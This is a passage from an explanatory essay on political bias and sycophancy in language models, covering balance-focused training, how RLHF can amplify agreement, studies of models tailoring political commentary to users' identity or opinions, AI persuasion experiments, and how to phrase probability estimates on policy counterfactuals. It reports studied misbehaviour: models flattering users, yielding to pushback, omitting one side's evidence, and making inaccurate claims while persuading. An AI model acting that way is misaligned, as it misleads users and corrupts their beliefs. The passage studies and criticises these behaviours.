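Multiplying them means that a useless reply earns nothing, however balanced it is. Other training prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. With about 500 prompts of each type, a small open model improved a great deal:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
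| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Phan and colleagues used a different judge for these scores than for training, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned one judge's preferences. The gains also carried over to tests the model had not trained on. But the name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading because the score averages separate ratings of each reply, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would get the same 50% as a model that half-helps both.

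For claims about effects, rewarding the midpoint is a more serious problem. Suppose the left-leaning sample answer attributes a 25% rise in killings to Florida's law, and the right-leaning one attributes a 5% fall to it. The midpoint is a 10% rise. If the right-leaning figure were a 25% fall instead, the midpoint would be no effect, even though the evidence would be the same. The judge mainly scores framing, not numbers, so the training may do less damage than this example suggests. But developers who use this training should exclude questions that evidence can answer, or reward accuracy on them separately.

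### Passing the tests with a wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked whether the 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment and whether the 2017 tax cuts raised wages. It answers each question in a hundred polite words and concludes that the policy probably did nothing. A paired-prompt test would find no bias, because the replies match in length, tone and willingness to answer. But given the evidence on the stimulus, the first answer is probably wrong.

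Measuring accuracy on each side doesn't remove the problem if researchers look only at the difference between the two scores. The table compares two invented models on findings that favour the left and findings that favour the right.

| Model | Accuracy when the left is right | Accuracy when the right is right | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Knows the research fairly well | 90% | 84% | 6 | 87% |

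The first model is perfectly even-handed but useless. The second favors one side, which its developers should try to correct, but it would give users on both sides far more correct answers.

An accurate model can also fail a test of even-handedness. The evidence is less favourable to the claim that stand-your-ground laws reduce killings than to the claim that gun permits do, so the model should be more sceptical of the first. It should also be more sceptical that rent control increases the supply of housing than that rent control reduces it. Phan and colleagues' judge treats uneven scepticism as a sign of bias, which is reasonable only if the two claims have similar support.

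Researchers could avoid this by keeping the evidence the same within each pair, as Abboud and colleagues did with their legal scenarios. They could describe an invented jobs law and the studies of it, and change only whether Democrats or Republicans had passed it. The model's estimate should be the same both times. This test would show whether a model gives one party more credit, but it would miss any mistake the model makes in both versions, such as ignoring a recession that began the same year. To catch those mistakes, researchers still have to compare the model's estimates with good studies of real policies, and publish its overall accuracy next to its even-handedness score.

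## When the user wants agreement

Many people who ask a language model about a counterfactual have already decided on the answer. They might write, "Confirm that unemployment would have been lower without the stimulus." Several kinds of request, including this one, can lead a model to move its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

| Pressure | Example | How the answer can bend |
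|---|---|---|
| Loaded premise | "Why did the stimulus make the recession worse?" | The model explains an effect that probably never occurred. |
| Stated identity | "As a conservative, I'd like your view of the stimulus." | The model guesses what a conservative would want to hear. |
| Invented consensus | "Economists now agree that it did nothing." | The model treats the claim as evidence. |
| Repeated pushback | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The model gives up a sound answer. |
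| Demand for "yes or no" | "Did it work? Yes or no." | The model rounds its estimate in the user's direction. |

Loaded words can work like a loaded premise. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests both, along with short biographies of the user. An invented consensus can also mislead a model, as in Yanjie He's test, where a line about "some analysts" cut accuracy by more than half. According to *SWAY* (2026), a 2025 comparison of several model families found that rebuttals with citations were the most likely to change a model's answer. Changing the answer would be reasonable if the model checked the citations, but a user can make one up.

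When users demand a "yes" or "no", a model's answers can mislead them even if its estimate never changes. Suppose a model puts the chance that a law reduced crime at 55%. If it says "yes" to a supporter and "no" to an opponent, both will think it has confirmed their view. A model that has to choose between "yes" and "no" should give everyone the more likely answer and add that the two are almost equally likely.

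### How training can reward agreement

Ethan Perez and colleagues described language models' tendency to agree with users in 2022 and found evidence that training on human ratings could make it worse. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then examined ratings that Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

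Developers usually collect such ratings by showing people two replies and asking which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices, and then train the language model to write replies that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Let p be the chance that the model agreed before this training. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If agreeing replies have an average weight of w₁ and correcting replies an average weight of w₀, then:

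new chance of agreeing = p × w₁ / [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀]

Agreement becomes more common whenever w₁ is larger than w₀. The table shows what happens if w₁ is twice w₀.

| Chance of agreeing before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |

A model that is undecided shifts its answer toward the user's view much more than one that is almost certain the user is wrong. Models are more often unsure about counterfactuals than about simple facts such as capital cities, so training that rewards agreement should make their answers about counterfactuals less reliable than their answers about simple facts.

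Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where corrections scored higher.

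Raters may prefer agreeable replies because those replies seem more supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Politically balanced training data would not solve the problem. If raters reward conservative answers to conservatives and progressive answers to progressives, the data will look balanced, but the model will learn to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief, though they have not tested their version in training. To apply the penalty, developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, and for a contested counterfactual they often don't.

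### Why counterfactuals are a weak point

If a model gives in to a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, anyone can check a map and see the mistake, but nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the stimulus. If the model concedes that it would have been lower, raters can't check that answer, so they may reward the reply that sounds most reasonable to them.

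The model can also give in without saying anything clearly false. It might begin with "unemployment would probably have been higher without the law", weaken that to "it may have been higher", and end with "it's possible that the law made things worse". The last statement is true of almost any policy, but the user will probably take it as agreement. Each step looks like humility, so this kind of sycophancy is hard to tell from honest uncertainty.

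Imagining an alternative can affect people's moral judgements even when they know the facts. After Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, the new administration falsely claimed that the crowd had been the largest ever. Behavioral Scientist's *When We Don't Find Lying Immoral* recounts that Trump's representatives implied more people would have come if the weather had been nicer or security less tight. Effron's *It could have been true* (2018) tested whether this sort of defence works. Bownds's *How not to mind if someone is lying* (2018) reports that 2,783 Americans from across the political spectrum read claims that the researchers correctly told them were false. Some claims appealed to Trump's supporters and others to his opponents.

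When a falsehood suited their politics, people who thought about how it could have been true considered it less unethical to tell, and judged a politician who told it to be more moral and less deserving of punishment. The effect was smaller for falsehoods that did not suit them, so the exercise widened the gap between the two sides' judgements. London Business School's *Politicians lies and the power of imagination* quotes Effron's explanation that a politician only has to get supporters to imagine that a statement could have been true, not convince them that it was. In later work, *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) argues that people tend to imagine alternatives that justify the judgement they already prefer.

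Effron's participants imagined alternative histories themselves, without chatbots. But a model can supply a plausible one in seconds, for either side. If a user asks how a politician's false statement about jobs could have been true, the model can answer but should also repeat that the statement was false. Otherwise it may help the user excuse the politician.

### Measuring political sycophancy

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of who the user is from the effect of what the user says. The researchers wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment on the news items. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives" or "Progressive Left". Others included a left-wing or right-wing opinion without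 saying who held it. Three judge models placed each reply on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models shifted toward the politics they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward an opinion the user stated. The table shows the gap between how far right and how far left identity and stated opinion each moved three of the models.

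| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi moved away from stated opinions. A test that used only opinions would miss how much Kimi adapted to a user's identity. Across all the models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinions (correlation of −0.76). When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right, giving more weight to the stereotype than to what the user had said.

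The replies also became less complete. The judges found that 9% of replies left out one side's facts when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had the user's identity, 28% when it had the user's opinion, and 39% when it had both. The user would have trouble noticing this, because the models had instructions not to mention the user's background.

These results concern the slant of a commentary and do not show that a model changed its estimate of any policy's effect. The judge models' scores also matched human ratings only moderately (0.63) in a check of 100 replies. But a user who sees only half of the evidence may come away with the wrong estimate even if every sentence they read is true.

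Models do not always adopt a user's bias directly. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) used 24,300 prompts to test eight models from 2024 for nine biases on general decision problems. The biases included loss aversion and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. Each model made its decision with no earlier message, after a neutral message from the user, and after a biased one.

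The biased message increased the models' own bias in six of the eight models, compared with no message. The increases were small, between 0.022 and 0.051 on starting scores of 0.34 to 0.44. Most of the increase came from having any earlier message. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Models were no more likely to show the user's particular bias than any other. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias can trigger resistance that models learned in training.

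None of these problems was political, and newer models may behave differently. But a neutral message is a useful control in political tests too. Without one, researchers who compare a partisan message with no message could blame the user's politics for a change that any opening remark would have caused.

### Persuading other people

A user who wants agreement may also want help winning an argument with someone else. Two large experiments published in 2025 show how well models can help and how helping affects their accuracy.

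*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, covers more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to change the minds of UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. Compared with having no persuasive conversation, talking to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. In a follow-up to an earlier test of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

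Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive methods.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
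|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

These averages imply about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the first case and nearly seven in the second. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and inaccurate claims did not seem to have any additional effect. A model may therefore be able to check its facts before writing a speech without making the speech much less persuasive.

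Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and about 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the effect on real voters could differ.

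The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, but the models still made substantially more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, across countries and models. A conservative who asks for a speech may therefore get a less reliable one than a progressive, even if the model is equally willing to help both. A paired-prompt test that compares only tone and effort would miss this.

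### Sincere answers and commissioned speeches

When a user asks whether the stimulus saved jobs, the model is answering sincerely and is responsible for its estimate. A speech the user requests arguing that the stimulus saved jobs is commissioned advocacy, and both the user and the model know that it presents a speaker's case and leaves things out. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction and does not treat requested persuasive writing as lying.

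A model can write a one-sided speech without endorsing the speech's claim about what would have happened under a different policy, by choosing true statements and saying where they come from. A speech for the stimulus could say, "The Congressional Budget Office estimates that as many as 3.3 million more Americans had jobs in 2010 because of this law." Leaving out CBO's low estimate of 0.7 million is normal in a speech. A speech against the stimulus could say, "The president's own advisers projected 7% unemployment by the end of 2010, and we got about 9.5%." Both figures are reported accurately, though the missed forecast is weak evidence that the law failed.

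If the user wants the speech to say that unemployment would have reached 20% without the law, the model should explain that it knows of no credible estimate that high and offer the highest one it can support. It should not invent a source. If the user reads the finished speech and asks, "So it really did save the economy?", the user wants a sincere answer, and the model should give the same estimate it would have given before writing the speech.

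People disagree about whether the model should add a caveat to a one-sided speech. Supporters argue that a speech can change minds for weeks and that its readers never see the original request. The user may also start to believe the speech, or repeat its weakest claim to someone who knows better. Opponents argue that a user who asks for a one-sided speech already knows it is one-sided and may find a lecture patronising. A note below the speech also disappears as soon as the user copies the text.

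Labels may have little effect even on readers who see them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinion by about 9.7 points on average, and telling readers that an AI wrote them made no significant difference. The label gave no information about accuracy, so a note about a specific weak claim could work better.

Adding caveats unevenly would be worse than adding none. If a model attached warnings only to conservative speeches, conservatives would have good reason to call it biased, and that perception could make it less able to correct people's mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most economists reject. ChatGPT changed fewer minds when participants had first read that it leaned toward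 the other party.

A sensible rule is to keep caveats out of the speech and add a short, separate note when a claim could embarrass the speaker. For the first speech, the model might note that CBO's range starts at 0.7 million. The model should apply the same standard to an opponent's speech.

### What should move the probability

Developers can test for sycophancy without knowing the true answer to a counterfactual. They ask the model for a probability, change one thing about the user's message, and ask again in a new conversation. The probability should change if the user has supplied evidence, but not if only the user's politics have changed.

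Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of the movement:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new information would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives an 85% chance that Florida's stand-your-ground law raised killings, which is odds of 85 to 15. A user is equally likely to say "I'm a gun owner" whether or not the law raised killings, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 85%. If the user instead shows the model a careful new study that would be three times as likely to appear had the law not raised killings, the ratio is one third. The odds should then fall to about 28 to 15, a probability of about 65%.

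| What the user adds | What should happen to the 85% |
|---|---|
| "I'm a conservative" or "I'm a progressive" | It stays the same. |
| "Everyone knows the law saved lives" | It stays the same. |
| The same objection for the third time | It stays the same. |
| A study that the model had not considered | It moves, depending on the study's quality. |
| A real error in the study that the model cited | It moves, depending on how much the estimate relied on that study. |

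A user's opinion adds almost no evidence about what a different gun law would have done, because millions of people are already known to hold each view. Opinions can be useful evidence about many other things, such as what is wrong with the user's car. But if a user helped draft the law and describes what happened, the model should treat that first-hand account as testimony, whatever the user's party.

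The test should also include equally strong evidence for each side. A study with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the other direction would raise the 85% to about 94%, a change of nine points instead of 20. Researchers should therefore compare changes in log odds, which would be the same size in both directions. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy this way, and asks for a probability with no opinion, with a third party's opinion and with the user's own. Comparing the last two shows whether the model is responding to the user in particular or to any opinion in the prompt.

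Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that much of the problem is of the second kind. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular answer was right. The models also followed false claims from sources other than the user, and they followed credible-looking sources more often than the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, so pleasing the user cannot be the whole explanation. Most models were also swayed nearly as easily by a user's report of a lookup result as by the same result from the lookup tool. If a user says that CBO has changed its estimate, a model should look up the report before changing its answer.

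In a further comparison, half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also didn't respond to most of the credible sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 responded to credible sources, but also to nearly all the others. Instructions to resist the user also made models less responsive to credible sources. When Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy from each of two small open models, those models also accepted fewer valid corrections. A developer who tests only whether the probability stays the same when the user's politics change could choose a model that doesn't respond to any evidence.

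## Writing the answer

In 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent recounts in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

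A language model can make the same mistake when it writes its answer. Even if it has a sound estimate of what would have happened without a policy, the user sees only what it writes and can be misled by poor wording.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

The IPCC, the international climate panel, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries. Only a small minority read "very likely" as the IPCC intended, and most took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham Now, Fordham University's news site. People generally read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than its scientists meant. In an earlier American study by the same group, people's readings also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change.

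Printing numbers beside the probability terms helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu (2016) proposed that the panel do this routinely and let authors narrow the range when the data allow, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

Even official definitions differ. The table compares the IPCC's terms with those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

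| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". If a model writes "likely" without a number, the user has to guess which usage applies, if either.

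### How models use the same words

Models may not use phrases such as "very likely" as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical readings of 115 phrases. They also had GPT-4o include such phrases in its answers to science questions and, for some phrases, calculated the value that best predicted whether the answers were right. People read "almost certain" as 92%, but its fitted value for GPT-4o was 68%. For "very likely", the figures were 85% and 36%.

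The fitted values are unreliable. "Likely" got a value of exactly zero, which would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word, and three different phrases shared a value of 0.355. GPT-4o is also an old model. When Duan and colleagues used the human values instead, the phrases still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. A model's "very likely" therefore carries some information, but a reader can't safely convert it into a probability.

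*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews other evidence of poor hedging. Models tend to favor sounding helpful and decisive over expressing doubt. In one study, they stated an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, however good the explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If newer models still do this, a user upset about a shooting may hear less about the uncertainty than one asking out of curiosity.

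Developers can adjust the wording after the model has written its answer. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) selects hedges that match a target level of confidence and has a model rewrite the answer to use them. But the researchers measured how confident each hedge sounds by asking a group of language models. If models read "very likely" differently from people, the rewritten answer will still mislead people, a problem developers can avoid by having the model state its confidence as a number.

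A model could also answer only when it is fairly sure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this loses many correct answers, because models are only moderately good at telling which of their answers are wrong. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding more than half of the correct answers. The model could still give those answers if it stated its doubts along with them.

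### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can tell how sure a model is. They had 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The participants could not see the models' internal probabilities.

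Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Participants gave much lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them spot mistakes. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

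Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not get more questions right themselves, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

These models are old, and the questions had known answers. For a counterfactual, matching the words to the model's internal confidence helps only if that confidence is reasonable. But the finding about length probably still applies. Three extra paragraphs on the history of the 2009 stimulus could make a user more confident in the model's estimate without adding any evidence.

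### Likelihood and confidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Imagine two estimates that mediators end wars 70% of the time. One comes from 10 wars, 7 of which ended, and the other from 1,000 wars, 700 of which ended. Mediators then go to 10 more wars, and only 2 end. The estimate from the small sample falls to 9 in 20, or 45%, while the one from the large sample becomes 702 in 1,010, still about 70%.

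Climate and intelligence assessments therefore use two scales, likelihood and confidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define likelihood by the percentages in the table above. They base confidence, with labels such as "medium confidence", on the evidence and the agreement about it, and tell authors not to treat it as a probability.

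Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A model that answers "fifty-fifty" about a policy nobody has studied makes this mistake, because the answer implies that someone has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. Sometimes scientists know the direction of an effect but not its size, which is roughly the case for the 2009 stimulus. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise scientists in this position to state their confidence in the direction and explain it.

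ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" leaves readers unsure whether "moderate" describes the evidence or the chance of an attack. The National Intelligence University reports that senior officials asked questions that showed they were confused by such sentences. ODNI also wants analysts to say what evidence would change their judgement, and not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

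The second scale, which rates the evidence, helps a user who comes across a new study next month judge whether it should move the estimate by one point or by thirty. Some statisticians would call this scale unnecessary because a well-formed probability already takes account of how good the evidence is, and they are right for somebody placing a single bet. In ordinary English, "I'm 70% confident" states a likelihood, so users could mistake a rating of the evidence for a probability. A model can avoid this confusion by giving the probability as a number and describing the evidence in plain words, such as "several good studies agree" or "there is almost no direct evidence".

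### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may worry that users won't trust a model that admits how much it doesn't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

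| What participants read | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Giving a range lowered trust slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The vague statement lowered trust by a full point and made the number seem less certain than the range did. The range was only about 5% either way, while people who saw the vague statement had to guess how wrong the figure might be.

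van der Bles and colleagues later varied the text of a live BBC News article. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In another of the experiments, adding only the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem any less certain. A model that writes "an estimated two million jobs" has probably not warned the user of anything.

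Other studies mostly have similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies infected with covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered both. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source.

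These results may not fully carry over to counterfactuals. The experiments mostly used invented settings and concerned quantities someone could in principle count, such as the number of people unemployed or in hospital, whereas no one could count the jobs that would have existed without the stimulus. CBO's range for the law's effect on jobs is also very wide, and Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) note in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that people may accept narrow ranges more readily.

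Disagreement among experts is harder to report without losing trust. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that disagreement never had positive effects in the studies covered, while numerical ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none. In a 2025 experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people rated the credibility of sources at 49 out of 100 when the information was ambiguous and 38 when the sources conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that disagreement had a much smaller negative effect across many studies, 0.12 standard deviations. A model still has to report real disagreement, but it can explain what the experts disagree about and which side has the better evidence.

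Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because people should rely less on weak evidence. In *effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people did rely less on information when a label described the evidence as low or uncertain in quality.

People can lose more trust in a source when a claim it presented as certain turns out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an experiment in which people read an announcement about a covid-19 vaccine and then learned that it worked less well than expected. Trust fell less among those who had been told about the uncertainty in the first announcement. A model that had presented CBO's first estimates of the stimulus as certain would have risked a similar loss of trust when CBO lowered its minimum estimate.

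In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) showed people evidence about vaccines or extreme weather that either fitted or contradicted their beliefs. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fitted their beliefs and raised it when it contradicted them. In the earlier experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found no difference between people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration, but all of them had read about the same migration figure. If Dries and colleagues are right, a model trained on users' ratings could learn to win trust by stating welcome findings flatly and hedging unwelcome ones, so that supporters and opponents of the stimulus would read different answers.

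### Too many hedges, or none

A reply that hedges every clause might read: "The stimulus may have had some effect on employment, although it could be argued that other factors might also have played a role, and it is difficult to say with certainty what would have happened." This is compatible with the law having saved five million jobs, saved none or destroyed a million, so the user learns nothing about its effect on employment.

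The opposite fault is to give a single figure, such as "The stimulus saved 2 million jobs." Two million is the midpoint of CBO's range for 2010, but CBO never offered it as the best estimate. An opponent can embarrass a user who repeats it by quoting the low end of the range, 0.7 million.

A better sentence expresses doubt about the effect's direction and size separately: "The stimulus very probably saved jobs in 2010, and the Congressional Budget Office puts the number between 0.7 million and 3.3 million." "Very probably" applies to the direction, and the range applies to the size. A writer can test a hedge by deleting it. The hedge is unnecessary if the sentence still doesn't overstate the evidence. Some sentences need no hedge, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts.

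### Three answers

The three replies below use evidence from earlier sections. The probabilities are judgements based on that evidence, not figures from the studies.

To a user who writes "the 2009 stimulus saved millions of jobs":

> It very probably saved jobs, though perhaps not millions. Compared with passing no stimulus, there's about a 90% chance that the law raised employment in 2010, and about a 50% chance that it raised it by two million people or more. The Congressional Budget Office estimates an increase of between 0.7 million and 3.3 million. The evidence that employment rose is good, but the size of the increase is much less certain because it depends on how much further activity each dollar of spending set off. Good studies of similar packages, in deep recessions with interest rates near zero, would change my estimate most.

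"Millions" needs its own probability because two million falls in the middle of CBO's range. The 50% is a rough estimate, not a way of saying "I don't know". The reply uses only CBO's count of employed people, because mixing in its full-time-equivalent figures would make the range look wider than it is.

To a user who writes "right-to-carry laws cut crime":

> Probably not. There's about an 80% chance that these laws raised violent crime on average, compared with stricter permit rules, and about a 10% chance that they cut it. One leading study's estimates of the increase range from 9% to 15%. RAND, which reviews gun research, gives the evidence for an increase its highest rating. Some researchers dispute this, mainly because they doubt that the states being compared are similar enough. I'd change my mind if several independent studies, using different comparison states, found that violent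 crime fell.

The reply gives the estimate first, then mentions the dispute and explains what it is about. Opening with "researchers disagree" would suggest an even split and could make every study seem less credible. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that the laws made little difference, which a choice between "cut" and "raised" would hide. The reply includes "on average" because the user's state may be different.

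To a user who writes "Russia would not have invaded Ukraine under Trump":

> That's possible, but I think it's less likely than not. If Trump had won in 2020, I'd put the chance of no full-scale invasion in 2022 at about one in three. That includes cases where Trump frightened Putin off and cases where he conceded enough to satisfy him. There's very little direct evidence, and a well-informed person could reasonably say 15% or 50%. The biggest unknown is how Putin expected each president to respond. Reliable accounts of what he told his advisers about them could change my estimate a lot.

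Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both chances, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. The range from 15% to 50% serves the same purpose as a "low confidence" label, and readers are less likely to misunderstand it.

Each reply is about a hundred words long. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations of about that length raised people's confidence. Theverdict and the probability therefore come early, before the user has read much that sounds authoritative. For a user in a hurry, the first two sentences of the replies on gun laws and Ukraine would be enough. The reply on the stimulus would also need CBO's range.

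### The same estimate for the opposite claim

If a user asserts the reverse, the opening has to change because the claim has changed. The estimate should not.

| The user's claim | How the reply opens | The estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus saved millions of jobs. | "It very probably saved jobs, though perhaps not millions." | 90% that employment rose, by 0.7 to 3.3 million |
| The stimulus didn't save any jobs. | "It very probably did." | 90% that employment rose, by 0.7 to 3.3 million |
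| Right-to-carry laws cut crime. | "Probably not." | 80% that violent crime rose, 10% that it fell |
| Right-to-carry laws increase crime. | "Probably, at least for violent crime." | 80% that violent crime rose, 10% that it fell |
| Russia would not have invaded under Trump. | "That's possible, but I think it's less likely than not." | One in three for no invasion, two in three for an invasion |
| Russia would have invaded under Trump too. | "Probably." | One in three for no invasion, two in three for an invasion |

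After the opening sentence, everything in the reply, including the main reason for doubt, can be the same word for word whether the user likes or dislikes the estimate. A model could easily give the doubts two sentences when the user dislikes the estimate and half a sentence when the user likes it. Developers can check for this by removing the opening sentences and comparing the two replies.

### What defenders of other rules would change

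Someone who thinks models should report what experts believe would remove the model's own percentages. The gun-law reply would end with RAND's rating, and the stimulus reply would cite the Chicago panel of economists. Users could check both, unlike the model's own 80%. But they couldn't tell from RAND's rating how likely the increase is, or from the panel's question whether "millions" is right. On Ukraine, the model would have almost nothing to report.

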